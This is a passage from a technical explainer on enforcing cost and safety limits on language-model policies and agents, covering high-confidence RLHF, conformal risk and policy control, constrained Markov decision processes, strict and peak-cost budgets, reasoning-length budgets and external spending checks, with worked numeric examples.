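With 100 settings, the correction is 0.056 for 1,000 data points and 0.018 for 10,000. With 10,000 data points, a developer who wants an expected cost of at most 0.2 would therefore use a limit of 0.182 when choosing. Doubling the number of settings to 200 only raises the correction from 0.018 to 0.019, so trying more settings makes little difference to the limit when there are plenty of data. The result requires a fallback setting whose true expected cost is within the lowered limit. Aldirawi and colleagues also prove that, for this way of choosing, no correction that shrinks faster than √(ln m/n) would be enough in general.

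### High-confidence RLHF

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* builds the held-out test into training. Its method, HC-RLHF, aims to keep the probability of releasing a policy whose expected cost exceeds the limit below a chosen δ, which is 10% in the main experiments.

The developer first splits the prompts into a large set for training and a smaller set for the final test, such as 72,000 and 4,000. Training then works as in Safe RLHF, with a changing price on cost, but under a stricter constraint:

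average cost + K × standard deviation of the cost ≤ d.

The factor K is four times the t-test margin for one training batch plus twice the margin for the final test, with both margins measured in standard deviations. These multiples allow for the repeated use of the same prompts during training and make the trained policy more likely to pass the final test.

Finally, the developer draws responses to the held-out prompts and applies the t-test. If the average cost plus the margin is within the limit, the method returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model or collect more data.

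The pessimism in training can substantially reduce the expected reward. With batches of 128 responses and 4,000 test prompts, K is about 0.5. In the example with three responses, the best policy under this constraint gives C only 10% of the time and B otherwise. Its average cost is 0.14 and its standard deviation is 0.12, so 0.14 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.2. The expected reward is 4.6 instead of 5.5. The final test would have allowed the policy to give C much more often, because the test's margin is only 0.02 standard deviations.

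The guarantee holds because the method releases a policy that is over the limit only if the upper bound it calculates is below the policy's true expected cost, and a valid bound falls below the true value with probability at most δ. This is true however the developer trained the policy. The proof assumes that the average cost follows a bell curve and that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as the test prompts. If the costs are bounded, the developer could use Hoeffding's inequality to avoid the first assumption.

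The guarantee also covers only the cost model's scores. Unlike Safe RLHF, HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons, so a cost of zero has no fixed meaning and the threshold is hard to interpret.

In 30 trials with the small model Qwen2-1.5B and 1,000 training prompts, every candidate passed the test and none exceeded the limit on a large separate dataset. This is just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that candidates exceed the limit less than 10% of the time. But since no candidate failed the test, the trials mostly show that the pessimistic training works, and provide little evidence of how well the test catches bad policies.

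Another experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at five thresholds, with one run of each on Llama-3.2-3B. Both met thresholds of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4o-mini judged HC-RLHF's responses more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%. It judged them more harmless in 46% and less harmless in 29%. As in the tests of RePO, the gain in helpfulness presumably comes from how well the training runs went, not from the stricter limit.

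δ bounds the chance that a policy over the cost limit passes the check. The share of released policies that are over the limit can be much higher. Suppose a developer sets δ = 0.1 and uses the method on 100 projects, and in 90 of them training produces a policy slightly over the limit. On average, up to 9 of these may pass. If 9 do, and all 10 policies within the limit pass as well, nearly half of the released policies are over the limit.

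### Conformal risk control

Another family of methods guarantees the limit only on average over the calibration data, and needs a much smaller margin. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) describes the basic method for choosing a setting, such as how confident a model must be in a claim to keep it in an answer. For each candidate setting, the developer adds up the costs on n calibration prompts, adds 1 for the next, unseen prompt, and divides by n + 1. The developer then chooses the least cautious setting for which this average is at most d.

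The added 1 is the cost assigned to the unseen prompt, set to the highest possible value. With 600 calibration prompts and a limit of 0.2, the measured average cost must be at most 0.199, compared with 0.15 under Hoeffding's inequality.

To see why this is enough, suppose each of the n + 1 prompts is equally likely to be the unseen one. If someone who knew all their costs chose a setting with an average cost of at most d, the expected cost of the unseen prompt would also be at most d. The developer doesn't know the unseen prompt's cost, but assuming it is as high as possible leads to a setting at least as cautious. If a more cautious setting never has a higher cost, the developer's expected cost is also within the limit.

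That last condition often fails. Suppose an answer contains one false claim, to which the model assigns 95% confidence, and four true claims, to which it assigns less than 90%. If the filter keeps all five, 20% of the claims are false. If it drops those below 90%, only the false claim remains, so 100% are false. Angelopoulos proves that the guarantee then depends on stability, which is roughly how much the cost changes when the method chooses its setting without one of the data points. If the cost hardly changes, the limit nearly holds.

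Prinster and colleagues modify the search instead. It starts with the safest setting, moves towards riskier ones and stops before the first that fails. In the case with 1,000 risky settings, it would stop at the first of them 99% of the time, so having many risky settings no longer creates many chances for one to pass by luck. This change alone doesn't guarantee that the expected cost stays within the limit, and they construct a case with three data points in which it is 1.5 times the limit. Their theorem therefore also requires the costs to change smoothly with the setting and the chosen setting to be stable when one data point is replaced.

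They tested this on the medical answers described earlier, using 70% of the questions for calibration and 30% for testing, in 25 random splits. At all 20 limits they tried, from 0.5% to 10%, the average share of false claims was at or below the limit. The method kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives, and often many more. One alternative, Learn Then Test, provides a guarantee that holds with high probability, so it needs a larger margin.

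### Controlling the policy itself

Prinster and colleagues presented conformal policy control at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. It adjusts the model's policy directly, whereas a filter on claims acts on a response after the model has written it. The method starts with two policies. The safe policy π₀ already has an expected cost within the limit, perhaps because it has been in use for a while. The optimised policy π_t has a high reward but an unknown and possibly high cost. The method finds a policy between them, using only costs recorded under the safe one.

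This is most useful when the developer can learn a response's cost only by acting on it, for example by running a laboratory test or seeing how advice affects a patient. If a cost model can score text directly, the developer can sample responses from the new policy privately and run the plain test without harming anyone.

The reference policy in the earlier examples has an expected cost of 0.28, so it doesn't qualify as safe under a limit of 0.2. Take instead a safe policy that gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and an optimised one with probabilities 0.01, 0.03 and 0.96. Their expected costs are 0.08 and 0.48. The method combines them by clipping:

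π_β(a|x) is proportional to min(π_t(a|x), β × π₀(a|x)).

Here β is a bound on the ratio of the two policies' probabilities, not the weight of the KL penalty as in the earlier formulas. With β = 1/6, the three minima are 0.01, 0.03 and 0.0167. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 18%, 53% and 29%. The clipping affects only C, which is 9.6 times as likely under the optimised policy as under the safe one.

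| Ratio bound β | A | B | C | Expected cost | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/60 or less (the safe policy) | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.08 | 2.80 |
| 0.05 | 33% | 50% | 17% | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.16 | 4.60 |
| 1/6 | 18% | 53% | 29% | 0.20 | 5.24 |
| 1 | 7% | 21% | 71% | 0.38 | 8.07 |
| 9.6 or more (the optimised policy) | 1% | 3% | 96% | 0.48 | 9.73 |

If the developer knew every cost and probability, the search would start at the top of this table and stop at β = 1/6, where the expected cost is exactly 0.2.

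### The allowance for the unseen response

In practice the developer has n responses from the safe policy with their recorded costs. For each candidate β, the program estimates the clipped policy's cost by importance weighting, with the weight w of a response equal to π_β(a|x)/π₀(a|x). It then adds one imaginary response that has the highest possible cost and the largest possible weight:

estimate = (Σ wᵢcᵢ + w_max × c_max) / (Σ wᵢ + w_max).

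Starting with the smallest β, the program raises it as long as the estimate is at most d.

Suppose costs can go up to 1, and a calibration set of 100 responses happens to contain exactly 60 As, 30 Bs and 10 Cs. At β = 1/6 the weights are in the proportions 0.017 for each A, 0.1 for each B and 0.167 for each C. The imaginary response also gets 0.167. The estimate is then 1.3/5.83 = 0.223, which is over the limit, so the search has to stop at a smaller β. Larger sets with the same proportions reduce the effect:

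| Calibration responses | Chosen β | True expected cost | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| 100 | 0.132 | 0.18 | 4.92 |
| 1,000 | 0.162 | 0.198 | 5.20 |
| Costs and probabilities known | 0.167 | 0.20 | 5.24 |

With six or fewer responses and an average cost of 0.08, even the safe policy fails the check, because adding one imaginary response with a cost of 1 raises the estimate above 0.2. The method then keeps the safe policy.

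The imaginary response gets more weight as β rises, because a less cautious policy could concentrate on a response that the safe policy almost never gave. Clipping limits this weight, since no response's probability can grow by more than a factor of β before the probabilities are rescaled.

### Drawing from the clipped policy

Nobody can add up the minima over all possible responses for real text, but rejection sampling makes this unnecessary. The operator's software draws a response from the safe policy, computes the ratio π_t(a|x)/π₀(a|x), and keeps the response with probability ratio/β, or always if the ratio is above β. If it rejects the response, it draws another. With β = 1/6, it keeps A 10% of the time, B 60% and C always. The responses it keeps have exactly the right proportions, 18% A, 53% B and 29% C.

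It keeps 34% of its draws on average, so each user's response takes about three draws. Drawing from the optimised policy also works, but it would take about 18 draws here, and most of the rejected draws would be C. When β is large, the clipped policy is close to the optimised one, so drawing from the optimised policy needs fewer draws than the first method. The operator can change the limit by recalibrating β, without retraining either model.

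### The theorem and its approximations

For costs between 0 and c_max, Prinster and colleagues prove that

expected cost ≤ d + max(d, c_max − d) × ε.

The term ε measures stability as the average relative change in the chosen β when one calibration response replaces another. If ε is 0.05, the limit is 0.2 and the maximum cost is 1, the theorem allows an expected cost of up to 0.24.

More data usually makes the choice more stable. In the example with 100 calibration responses, replacing one C with an A raises β by 9%. With 1,000 responses, the same replacement raises β by 1%.

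The theorem assumes that the safe policy is within the limit and that any response one policy can give, the others can give too. It does not assume that the cost changes smoothly with the response. Clipping ensures that the policy changes smoothly with β, and the developer can check this because it depends only on the model's own probabilities.

The software uses several approximations that the theorem doesn't cover. If the calibration data come from several rounds with different policies, the exact weights involve a sum over all possible orders of the data. The software instead treats the data as independent draws from a mixture of the past policies, which makes no difference when the data are independent and come from a single safe policy. It also estimates the sum of the minima from a sample, and takes w_max to be the largest weight among sampled responses. If the sample misses the response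 with the largest weight, the allowance is too small.

### Tests outside conversation

The direct tests of policy control involve choosing data and designing sequences. In the data tests, a program learns to predict a number, such as the noise of an aircraft wing section, and selects which records to learn from next. It tends to select records whose predictions are uncertain, and an artificial rule often marks these as "infeasible". The three datasets had 1,503, 8,192 and 33,005 records. The program started with 48 records, only about ten of them for calibration, and then chose ten more. Policy control kept the rate of infeasible choices at the 20% limit on all three datasets, and in some cases the predictions were better than without control.

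The other test is the only one in which the method controls a language model. The model is a version of Pythia with 14 million parameters, trained to improve 32-token sequences in an artificial task that imitates protein design. A sequence is infeasible if it contains a forbidden pair of neighbouring tokens. Over 20 rounds of preference training, the share of infeasible sequences quickly rose above 80% without control, but followed the chosen limit when the method was used. Limits above 60% gave slightly better sequences than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

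These results support the claim that some caution can speed up a search, but they don't show that the method can enforce the much lower limits a developer would want for harm to users. A 60% limit makes sense only when a failure does no more than waste a trial.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee holds on average over both prompts and calibration sets, so harmless prompts can still offset a dangerous one. Prinster and colleagues say that this makes the guarantee less informative about individual decisions. A developer could calibrate a separate β for each category of prompt, but each category would need its own data.

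The check also assumes that the prompts in use resemble those in the calibration set. If people discover a new way to ask for dangerous instructions, the recorded costs become a poor guide to the costs after deployment. The developer then has to detect the change and calibrate again, or accept that the actual cost may exceed the limit.

Nobody seems to have tested policy control on a large language model, and it may take a lot of computation when responses are long. Suppose each of 1,000 tokens is a choice between two words that are equally likely under the safe policy, and the optimised policy gives one of them a probability of 0.6. With β = 1, only about one draw in 700 would be accepted, whichever policy the draws came from. A smaller β makes draws from the safe policy more likely to be accepted, but only by keeping the clipped policy closer to the safe one. The optimised policy therefore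 has to be fairly close to the safe policy already if users are to get much of its benefit with a reasonable amount of computation.

### On average or with high probability

The example with 100 calibration responses shows the difference between the two kinds of guarantee. The number of Cs among them varies by chance. If there are 10, the chosen policy has a true expected cost of 0.18. If there are 15, the cost is about 0.15, which is lower than it needs to be. If there are 5, the method chooses a β of about 0.23, and the true cost is also about 0.23. Over all possible calibration sets, the average cost is below 0.2, but the chosen policy exceeds the limit in about 23% of them.

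A method that guarantees the limit with 95% probability would have to reduce that 23% to 5%, which would usually lower the reward. It still would not limit how far the remaining policies might exceed the limit. Prinster and colleagues point out that neither guarantee is always stronger.

The average is a reasonable standard for an operator who recalibrates often and cares about the total, because periods over the limit and periods under it then balance out. It is much less reassuring for a single launch that will run unchanged for a year, because users get whichever policy that one calibration set produced.

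HC-RLHF can only accept or reject the policy that training has produced, while policy control can turn an unsafe policy into one that is usually within the limit. A cautious developer could combine the two ideas by calibrating β on one dataset and then testing the clipped policy on another with Hoeffding's inequality. If the calibration aimed for 0.15, the average measured on 600 test responses would exceed 0.15 about half of the time, and the policy would fail the test. Aiming for 0.13 would make a pass likely but reduce the reward somewhat.

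## Limits that cover a task with many steps

An agent that calls tools may take hundreds of actions to finish a task, and small costs from each action can add up to a large total. Its developers therefore need to limit the cost of the whole task. The simplest choice is a limit on expected total cost, but partway through a task this limit can seem loose or strict, depending on what has happened so far.

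### From one response to a whole run

A run is one attempt at a task, from start to finish. At step t the task is in a state sₜ, which contains everything that affects what can happen next. The agent takes an action aₜ, here a single message or tool call, which brings a reward r(sₜ,aₜ) and a cost c(sₜ,aₜ). The task then moves to a new state with probability P(s′|s,a). The history is the record of all states and actions so far. A constrained Markov decision process asks for the policy that solves

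maximise E[Σ r(sₜ,aₜ)] subject to E[Σ c(sₜ,aₜ)] ≤ d.

The reward and cost sums include every step of a run, and the expectations average over randomness in the agent's choices and in the environment. For tasks with no fixed end, researchers usually multiply the reward and cost at step t by γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1, to keep the sums finite.

Treating a whole run as one big action doesn't work, because the agent can't choose what the tools return. A policy does determine ρ(s,a), the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s. The expected totals are linear in these numbers, so the problem is again a linear programme:

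maximise Σ ρ(s,a) r(s,a) subject to Σ ρ(s,a) c(s,a) ≤ d,

with one more equation for each state, which requires the expected number of departures to equal the expected number of arrivals. Putting a price on cost therefore works here as it does for single responses.

If every conversation with a language model is a separate state, there are too many states to list. Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, show that a few facts can be enough to define the state in routine work. For an agent that helps customers repair their phone service, the state consists of the kind of problem, whether it is fixed, anything that blocks a fix, and the checks still to try. They estimate the outcomes and costs of each move from past conversations and compute the lowest-cost policy once. A controller then follows that policy and calls the model only when the state doesn't determine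 the next move. With this controller, the share of test tasks solved by the open model Qwen3.8-27B rose from 29% to 96%, with 93% fewer model calls. Language models played the customers, who may vary less than real ones. Vatsa and Eiers minimise cost without setting a limit on it, but the same states and estimates could go into the linear programme above.

### Early actions and later costs

Suppose an agent moves a company's data to a new server, and cost is measured in hours of website downtime. Nine times out of ten nothing goes wrong, and the reward is 10. One time in ten the agent finds the data locked. It can then take the website offline for an hour and finish the job, for a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, or hand the job to an engineer, for a reward of 2 and no cost. The limit on expected cost is 0.1 per job.

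Suppose the agent can inspect the data first. Inspection causes no downtime, but it reduces the reward by 0.3 and lowers the chance of a lock to 2%. Under the limit of 0.1, inspection isn't worthwhile, because the agent can finish every job without it and earn 10. If the limit is 0.05, an agent that never inspects can finish only half of the locked jobs and earns 9.6, while one that always inspects can finish all of them and earns 9.7. The value of the first action therefore depends on a limit that matters only much later, and training has to learn this from runs with dozens of other actions in between.

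### Why a good plan can break its own limit

Without the inspection, and with the limit again at 0.1 hours, the best policy finishes every job, since a 10% chance of an hour offline gives an expected downtime of exactly 0.1 hours. But once the agent finds the data locked, the expected downtime is an hour, ten times the limit. If the agent applied the limit afresh at that point, it would finish one locked job in ten and hand over the rest.

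In an ordinary Markov decision process, a policy that is best from the start is also best from every state it can reach, by Bellman's principle of optimality. Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that limits on expected frequencies can break this principle, even when only one policy is optimal.

Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, reproduce Haviv's example, in which the conflict goes the other way. The system may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states, on average. With probability 0.5, it enters a part where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states, whatever the controller does. Otherwise it reaches a state y, where the controller chooses between action a, which earns $10 per step, and action b, which earns $20 per step but puts the system in bad states 10% of the time. A controller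 planning from the start has to choose a, because b would bring the average to 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%, which is over the limit. A controller planning from y would choose b, because 10% is within the limit and b earns twice as much.

Chong and colleagues answer that the policy is still optimal at y if the limit there is what the other branches have left over:

limit at y = (original limit − expected cost of the other branches) / probability of reaching y.

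In Haviv's example this is (0.125 − 0.5 × 0.2)/0.5 = 0.05, which rules out b. In the data example it is (0.1 − 0)/0.1 = 1, which allows the hour offline.

This fixes the mathematics, but Chong and colleagues concede that it may not satisfy Haviv. The limit at y depends on branches the system can no longer enter, and it can become unreasonably loose in unlikely states. If the data were locked only once in a thousand jobs, the formula would allow 100 hours of downtime for that job. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) instead derives a "risk-to-go" rule, which gives a policy that stays optimal as the task unfolds, and applies the rule to Haviv's example.

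As with the mixed policy for a single prompt, the original plan of finishing every job is reasonable if the limit is meant to cap the company's total downtime, but not if each job belongs to a different customer.

### Limiting the cost still to come

Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, put the limit on every point in the task. After every history h that the policy can reach, the expected cost from then on must satisfy

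E[future cost | h] ≤ θ(s),

where θ(s) is a threshold for the current state s. With a threshold of 0.1 everywhere, the agent may finish a locked job only one time in ten. Cheap runs can no longer make up for expensive ones once the agent knows which kind of run it is in.

The change makes memory useful. Suppose half of the jobs come from a hospital, which accepts no downtime, and half from a shop, which accepts an hour. Both lead to the same final state, where a risky action has reward 1 and cost 1. A policy that depends only on the current state must treat both customers the same, so it can never take the risky action and earns nothing. A policy that remembers the customer can take the action only for the shop and earn 0.5 on average. Under an ordinary limit on expected total cost, a policy never needs such memory.

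A developer could add the customer to the state, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the task. Gan and Mandal prove that finding even an approximately optimal policy that uses no memory is NP-hard, but that policies with memory are easier to find. For each state, their algorithm computes which pairs of expected future reward and expected future cost a permitted policy can achieve. The agent starts with the pair that has the highest reward. At each step, the algorithm uses the current pair to choose probabilities for the next action and a new pair for each state that may follow. The agent therefore has to remember only two numbers, however long the task is.

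The algorithm runs in polynomial time and can make both the loss of reward and any excess over a threshold arbitrarily small. But it needs a finite list of states and known transition probabilities, which a company rarely has for an agent that browses the web. The limit also applies only to the expected cost, and in the data example one job in a hundred still takes the website offline.

### A budget that no run may exceed

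A car can't run on expected fuel. With this example, McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue for a budget B that the accumulated cost must never exceed at any step of any run. In the data example the three kinds of limit lead to different policies:

| Limit of 0.1 hours on | Locked jobs finished | Expected reward | Expected downtime | Longest downtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
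| expected total cost from the start | 100% | 10 | 0.1 hours | 1 hour |
| expected future cost after every history | 10% | 9.28 | 0.01 hours | 1 hour |
| total cost of every run | 0% | 9.2 | 0 | 0 |

With a strict budget, the best action depends on what the agent has already spent. Suppose an agent has $4 and must first make a search that costs either $1 or $3, with equal probability. It can then buy a report for $3, which earns a reward of 10. If the agent keeps track of its spending, it buys the report after a $1 search and earns 5 on average. If it doesn't, it can never buy the report without risking going over budget. McMahan and Zhu prove that an agent that doesn't track its spending can lose an arbitrarily large amount of reward, even with one state, two actions and two steps.

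As with a limit on each response, choosing at random can't increase the best expected reward.

With a strict budget, the problem again includes the knapsack problem as a special case. Each step offers one item, and the agent either leaves it or takes it, which adds the item's value to the reward and its weight to the cost. Finding the best policy is therefore NP-hard even with a single state and whole-number costs. With two budgets, such as one for tokens and one for money, finding any policy that respects both is NP-hard in general. If the agent can stop at any time at zero cost, finding a policy within both budgets is easy, because the agent can stop immediately, but finding the best policy is still hard.

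Under the strict limit, a small change in the budget can also have a large effect. In the earlier example of buying data sources, lowering the budget from 50 to 49 cuts the best value from 220 to 180 under the strict limit, but only from 240 to 236 under the average limit.

McMahan and Zhu add the amount spent so far to the state and remove every action that might take the total over the budget. This leaves an ordinary problem without a limit, which standard methods can solve. The approach is practical when costs are coarse, because the amount spent can then take few values. For example, if an agent has $2 and every price is in whole cents, there are at most 201 possible amounts. For finer costs, they give an algorithm that matches the best reward but may overspend by a small chosen margin. It runs in polynomial time as long as no single cost is too large.

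### A limit on the worst single step

Sometimes the highest cost at any one step matters more than the total cost. In *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) limit the expected highest cost in a run. They prove that under such a limit, maximising the reward minus a multiple of that cost can miss the best policy, even when the problem has only two states and some policy is strictly within the limit.

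This can happen in a task with just two steps. At each step, the agent chooses either a careful action with no reward or cost, or a bold one with reward 1 and cost 1. The expected highest cost may be at most 0.5. A policy that takes the bold action with probability p at each step has an expected reward of 2p, and its expected highest cost is the chance of at least one bold action, 1 − (1 − p)². The best such policy within the limit has p = 0.29 and an expected reward of 0.59. The policy with the highest score always takes the bold action if the price is below 2, and always takes the careful one if the price is above 2. At exactly 2, these two policies tie, and every policy with p between 0 and 1 scores lower. No price therefore leads to p = 0.29, and the bound from pricing is 1, well above 0.59.

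This happens because a second bold action doesn't raise the peak cost. The expected peak cost is therefore not a sum over steps, and isn't linear in ρ(s,a). A policy that remembers its first choice can be bold twice in half of the runs and careful twice in the others, earning an expected reward of 1 within the limit. In this case at least, penalising cost fails only because the policy has no memory.

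Mukhopadhyay and colleagues replace the Lagrange multiplier with a rule that reduces whichever is larger, the violation of the limit or a scaled-down measure of lost reward. They prove that this keeps any violation below a chosen size without losing reward, and test the rule on simulated control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. If no single action may exceed the threshold, the problem is often simpler, since one can remove the forbidden actions in advance.

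### Token budgets for reasoning models

A model that reasons step by step before answering also makes a long series of choices, where each token is an action with a cost of one unit. LACONIC, the method of Liu and colleagues, limits the average response length. It penalises a response only for tokens beyond the budget, but raises or lowers the penalty's weight according to the average total length. When Liu and colleagues penalised every token instead, responses became extremely short early in training and the reward fell sharply. They also cap the weight so that a long correct answer always scores higher than a short wrong one.

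They trained the same small mathematics model with four budgets. In training, the average length stayed close to each budget. The tests gave a different picture:

| Training budget | Average length, four tests | Average length, competition problems (AIME) | Average length, MATH test | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2,462 | 3,976 | 1,556 | 50.3% |
| 1,750 | 2,410 | 3,803 | 1,516 | 49.1% |
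| 1,500 | 2,119 | 3,458 | 1,353 | 48.3% |
| 1,000 | 1,643 | 2,665 | 1,049 | 47.1% |

A lower budget gave shorter responses every time, so the method clearly works for controlling length. However, the average length exceeded the budget across the four tests combined, though it stayed within budget on some of the easier ones. The harder problems explain part of the excess. Another reason is probably that training cut off every response at about 4,000 tokens, while the tests allowed 32,000, so the longest responses counted for much less in the training average. A second model, trained with a budget of 1,500 tokens, averaged 2,914 in the tests. That was still 71% fewer than before training, and the share of problems it solved fell from 46.7% to 44.6%.

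*Think Smarter not Harder* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) limits the share of long responses instead of the average length. The model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, can solve a problem once or make up to eight attempts within one response, stopping when an answer has come up three times. For each training batch, a solver chooses which correct responses the model learns from. It favours long responses where repeated attempts help most, and keeps their share within a limit of 25%, 50% or 75%.

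The limits held almost exactly in training. On 500 test problems, the limits of 25% and 50% still held at the end of training, but the model with a limit of 75% gave long responses almost every time. Yu and colleagues attribute this failure to differences between the training and test problems, and their training set had only about 10,000 prompts. The model with the 25% limit learned to avoid unnecessary attempts, using repeated attempts on only 2% of the easiest problems. At their best points in training, the models with limits of 25%, 50% and 75% solved 54.2%, 55.4% and 57.0% of the test problems, using 2.24, 2.16 and 4.32 attempts per response. The original model solved about 51.3%. The strictest limit didn't give the fewest attempts, which is possible because the limits restrict the share of long responses, not the number of attempts in each one.

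### Routing between a small and a large model

*Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (Si, Jang and colleagues, 2025) swaps the roles of cost and quality by minimising the money spent on calls to a large model, subject to a limit on unreliability. In each of up to four rounds, a small Llama model reasons about a question and answers it. GPT-4o then judges the answer and suggests a correction. This call is cheap because its input is long but its output is short. A small network decides whether to accept the Llama model's answer, accept GPT-4o's, or go to another round.

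To guarantee reliability, the system may return several answers. It follows every option whose probability is above a threshold, which it adjusts during training and then fixes using 200 held-out questions. The target is to cover at least 90% of questions. A question counts as covered if the returned set contains the right answer, or if no route through the four rounds would give the right answer.

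| Questions and small model | Coverage | Cost for the test set | Cheapest alternative with 90% coverage | Answers returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Llama 2 7B | 90.2% | 6.6 cents | 7.8 cents | 2.4 |
| HotpotQA, Llama 3.2 3B | 90.1% | 7.1 cents | 8.0 cents | 3.2 |
| MMLU, Llama 2 7B | 92.0% | 7.9 cents | 17.0 cents | 2.1 |
| MMLU, Llama 3.2 3B | 90.1% | 10.8 cents | 12.1 cents | 2.7 |

The limit held in all four cases, probably because Si and colleagues calibrated the final policy on fresh questions, a step that the two methods for reasoning length lack. But 90% coverage guarantees much less than 90% accuracy. Someone who receives three answers still has to choose among them, and the definition of coverage doesn't count it as a failure when neither model can answer a question. The method also sets no budget for a single question, apart from the maximum of four rounds.

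### When to stop a run from outside

None of these trained limits can prevent one run from becoming very expensive. Suppose 95% of runs cost $1, and in the other 5% the agent gets stuck in a loop and spends $21. The average cost is $2, which satisfies an expected cost limit of $2. A program that stops every run at $5 does not affect the $1 runs and lowers the average to $1.20.

Microsoft described such a program, TokenOps, in 2026. Before each call, it calculates the highest possible price from the length of the input and a cap on the length of the output, then adds this to what the run has already spent. If the total would exceed the budget, it shortens the permitted output or halts the run. At about 80% of the budget, it switches to a cheaper model and instructs the agent to answer from what it has. Ordinary code applies all these rules, so the model does not decide whether to halt the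 run.

Agents working on the same task have to share one spending record. In an early version, two agents each kept their own count, so a budget of $2 allowed them to spend $4 together while every check passed. The default version still reads a local copy and corrects it after each call, which is fast but may let agents working at the same time overshoot the budget slightly. A strict check has to read the shared record before every call.

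In 27 trials, the average cost fell from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents, and the number of runs finishing within the cap rose from 18 to 26. The sample is small, and the check doesn't show whether the spending produced a correct answer. Microsoft also points out that sending easy work to cheaper models, as Si and colleagues do, lowers the expected cost but doesn't bound the worst-case cost.

A model trained to meet an average cost limit should also have an outside check if a single high-cost run would do real damage, or if its tasks may differ from those in training. Checking tokens and money adds so little overhead that leaving the check out is hard to justify. Stating the budget in the prompt does not replace the check, since the strong models that Liu, Tian and colleagues tested often exceeded budgets they were given this way.

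The trained limit is still useful because a check alone doesn't teach an agent to use its budget well, and a run that stops halfway may have used the whole budget and produced nothing. Stopping can also do harm, for instance when the agent is halfway through moving a company's data to a new server. The agent should therefore see how much of its budget is left, and the budget should include a reserve for finishing or undoing the work.

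Harm is harder to check in this way than money, because software often can't tell what an action will damage before the agent takes it. But software can check in advance whether the action is permitted. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that offer help without being asked, combines the two kinds of limit in one formulation. Interruptions, questions and loss of privacy must stay within their budgets on average. At every step, the action must also be allowed by a record of verified permissions, and its estimated chance of severe loss must be below a set level. Tang and colleagues argue that authorisation must be a strict requirement like this, not a penalty.

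Like the decoding settings, an outside check changes the policy that users get. Developers should therefore leave it on when they measure the average cost, and count any run it stops as a failure when they measure the reward.
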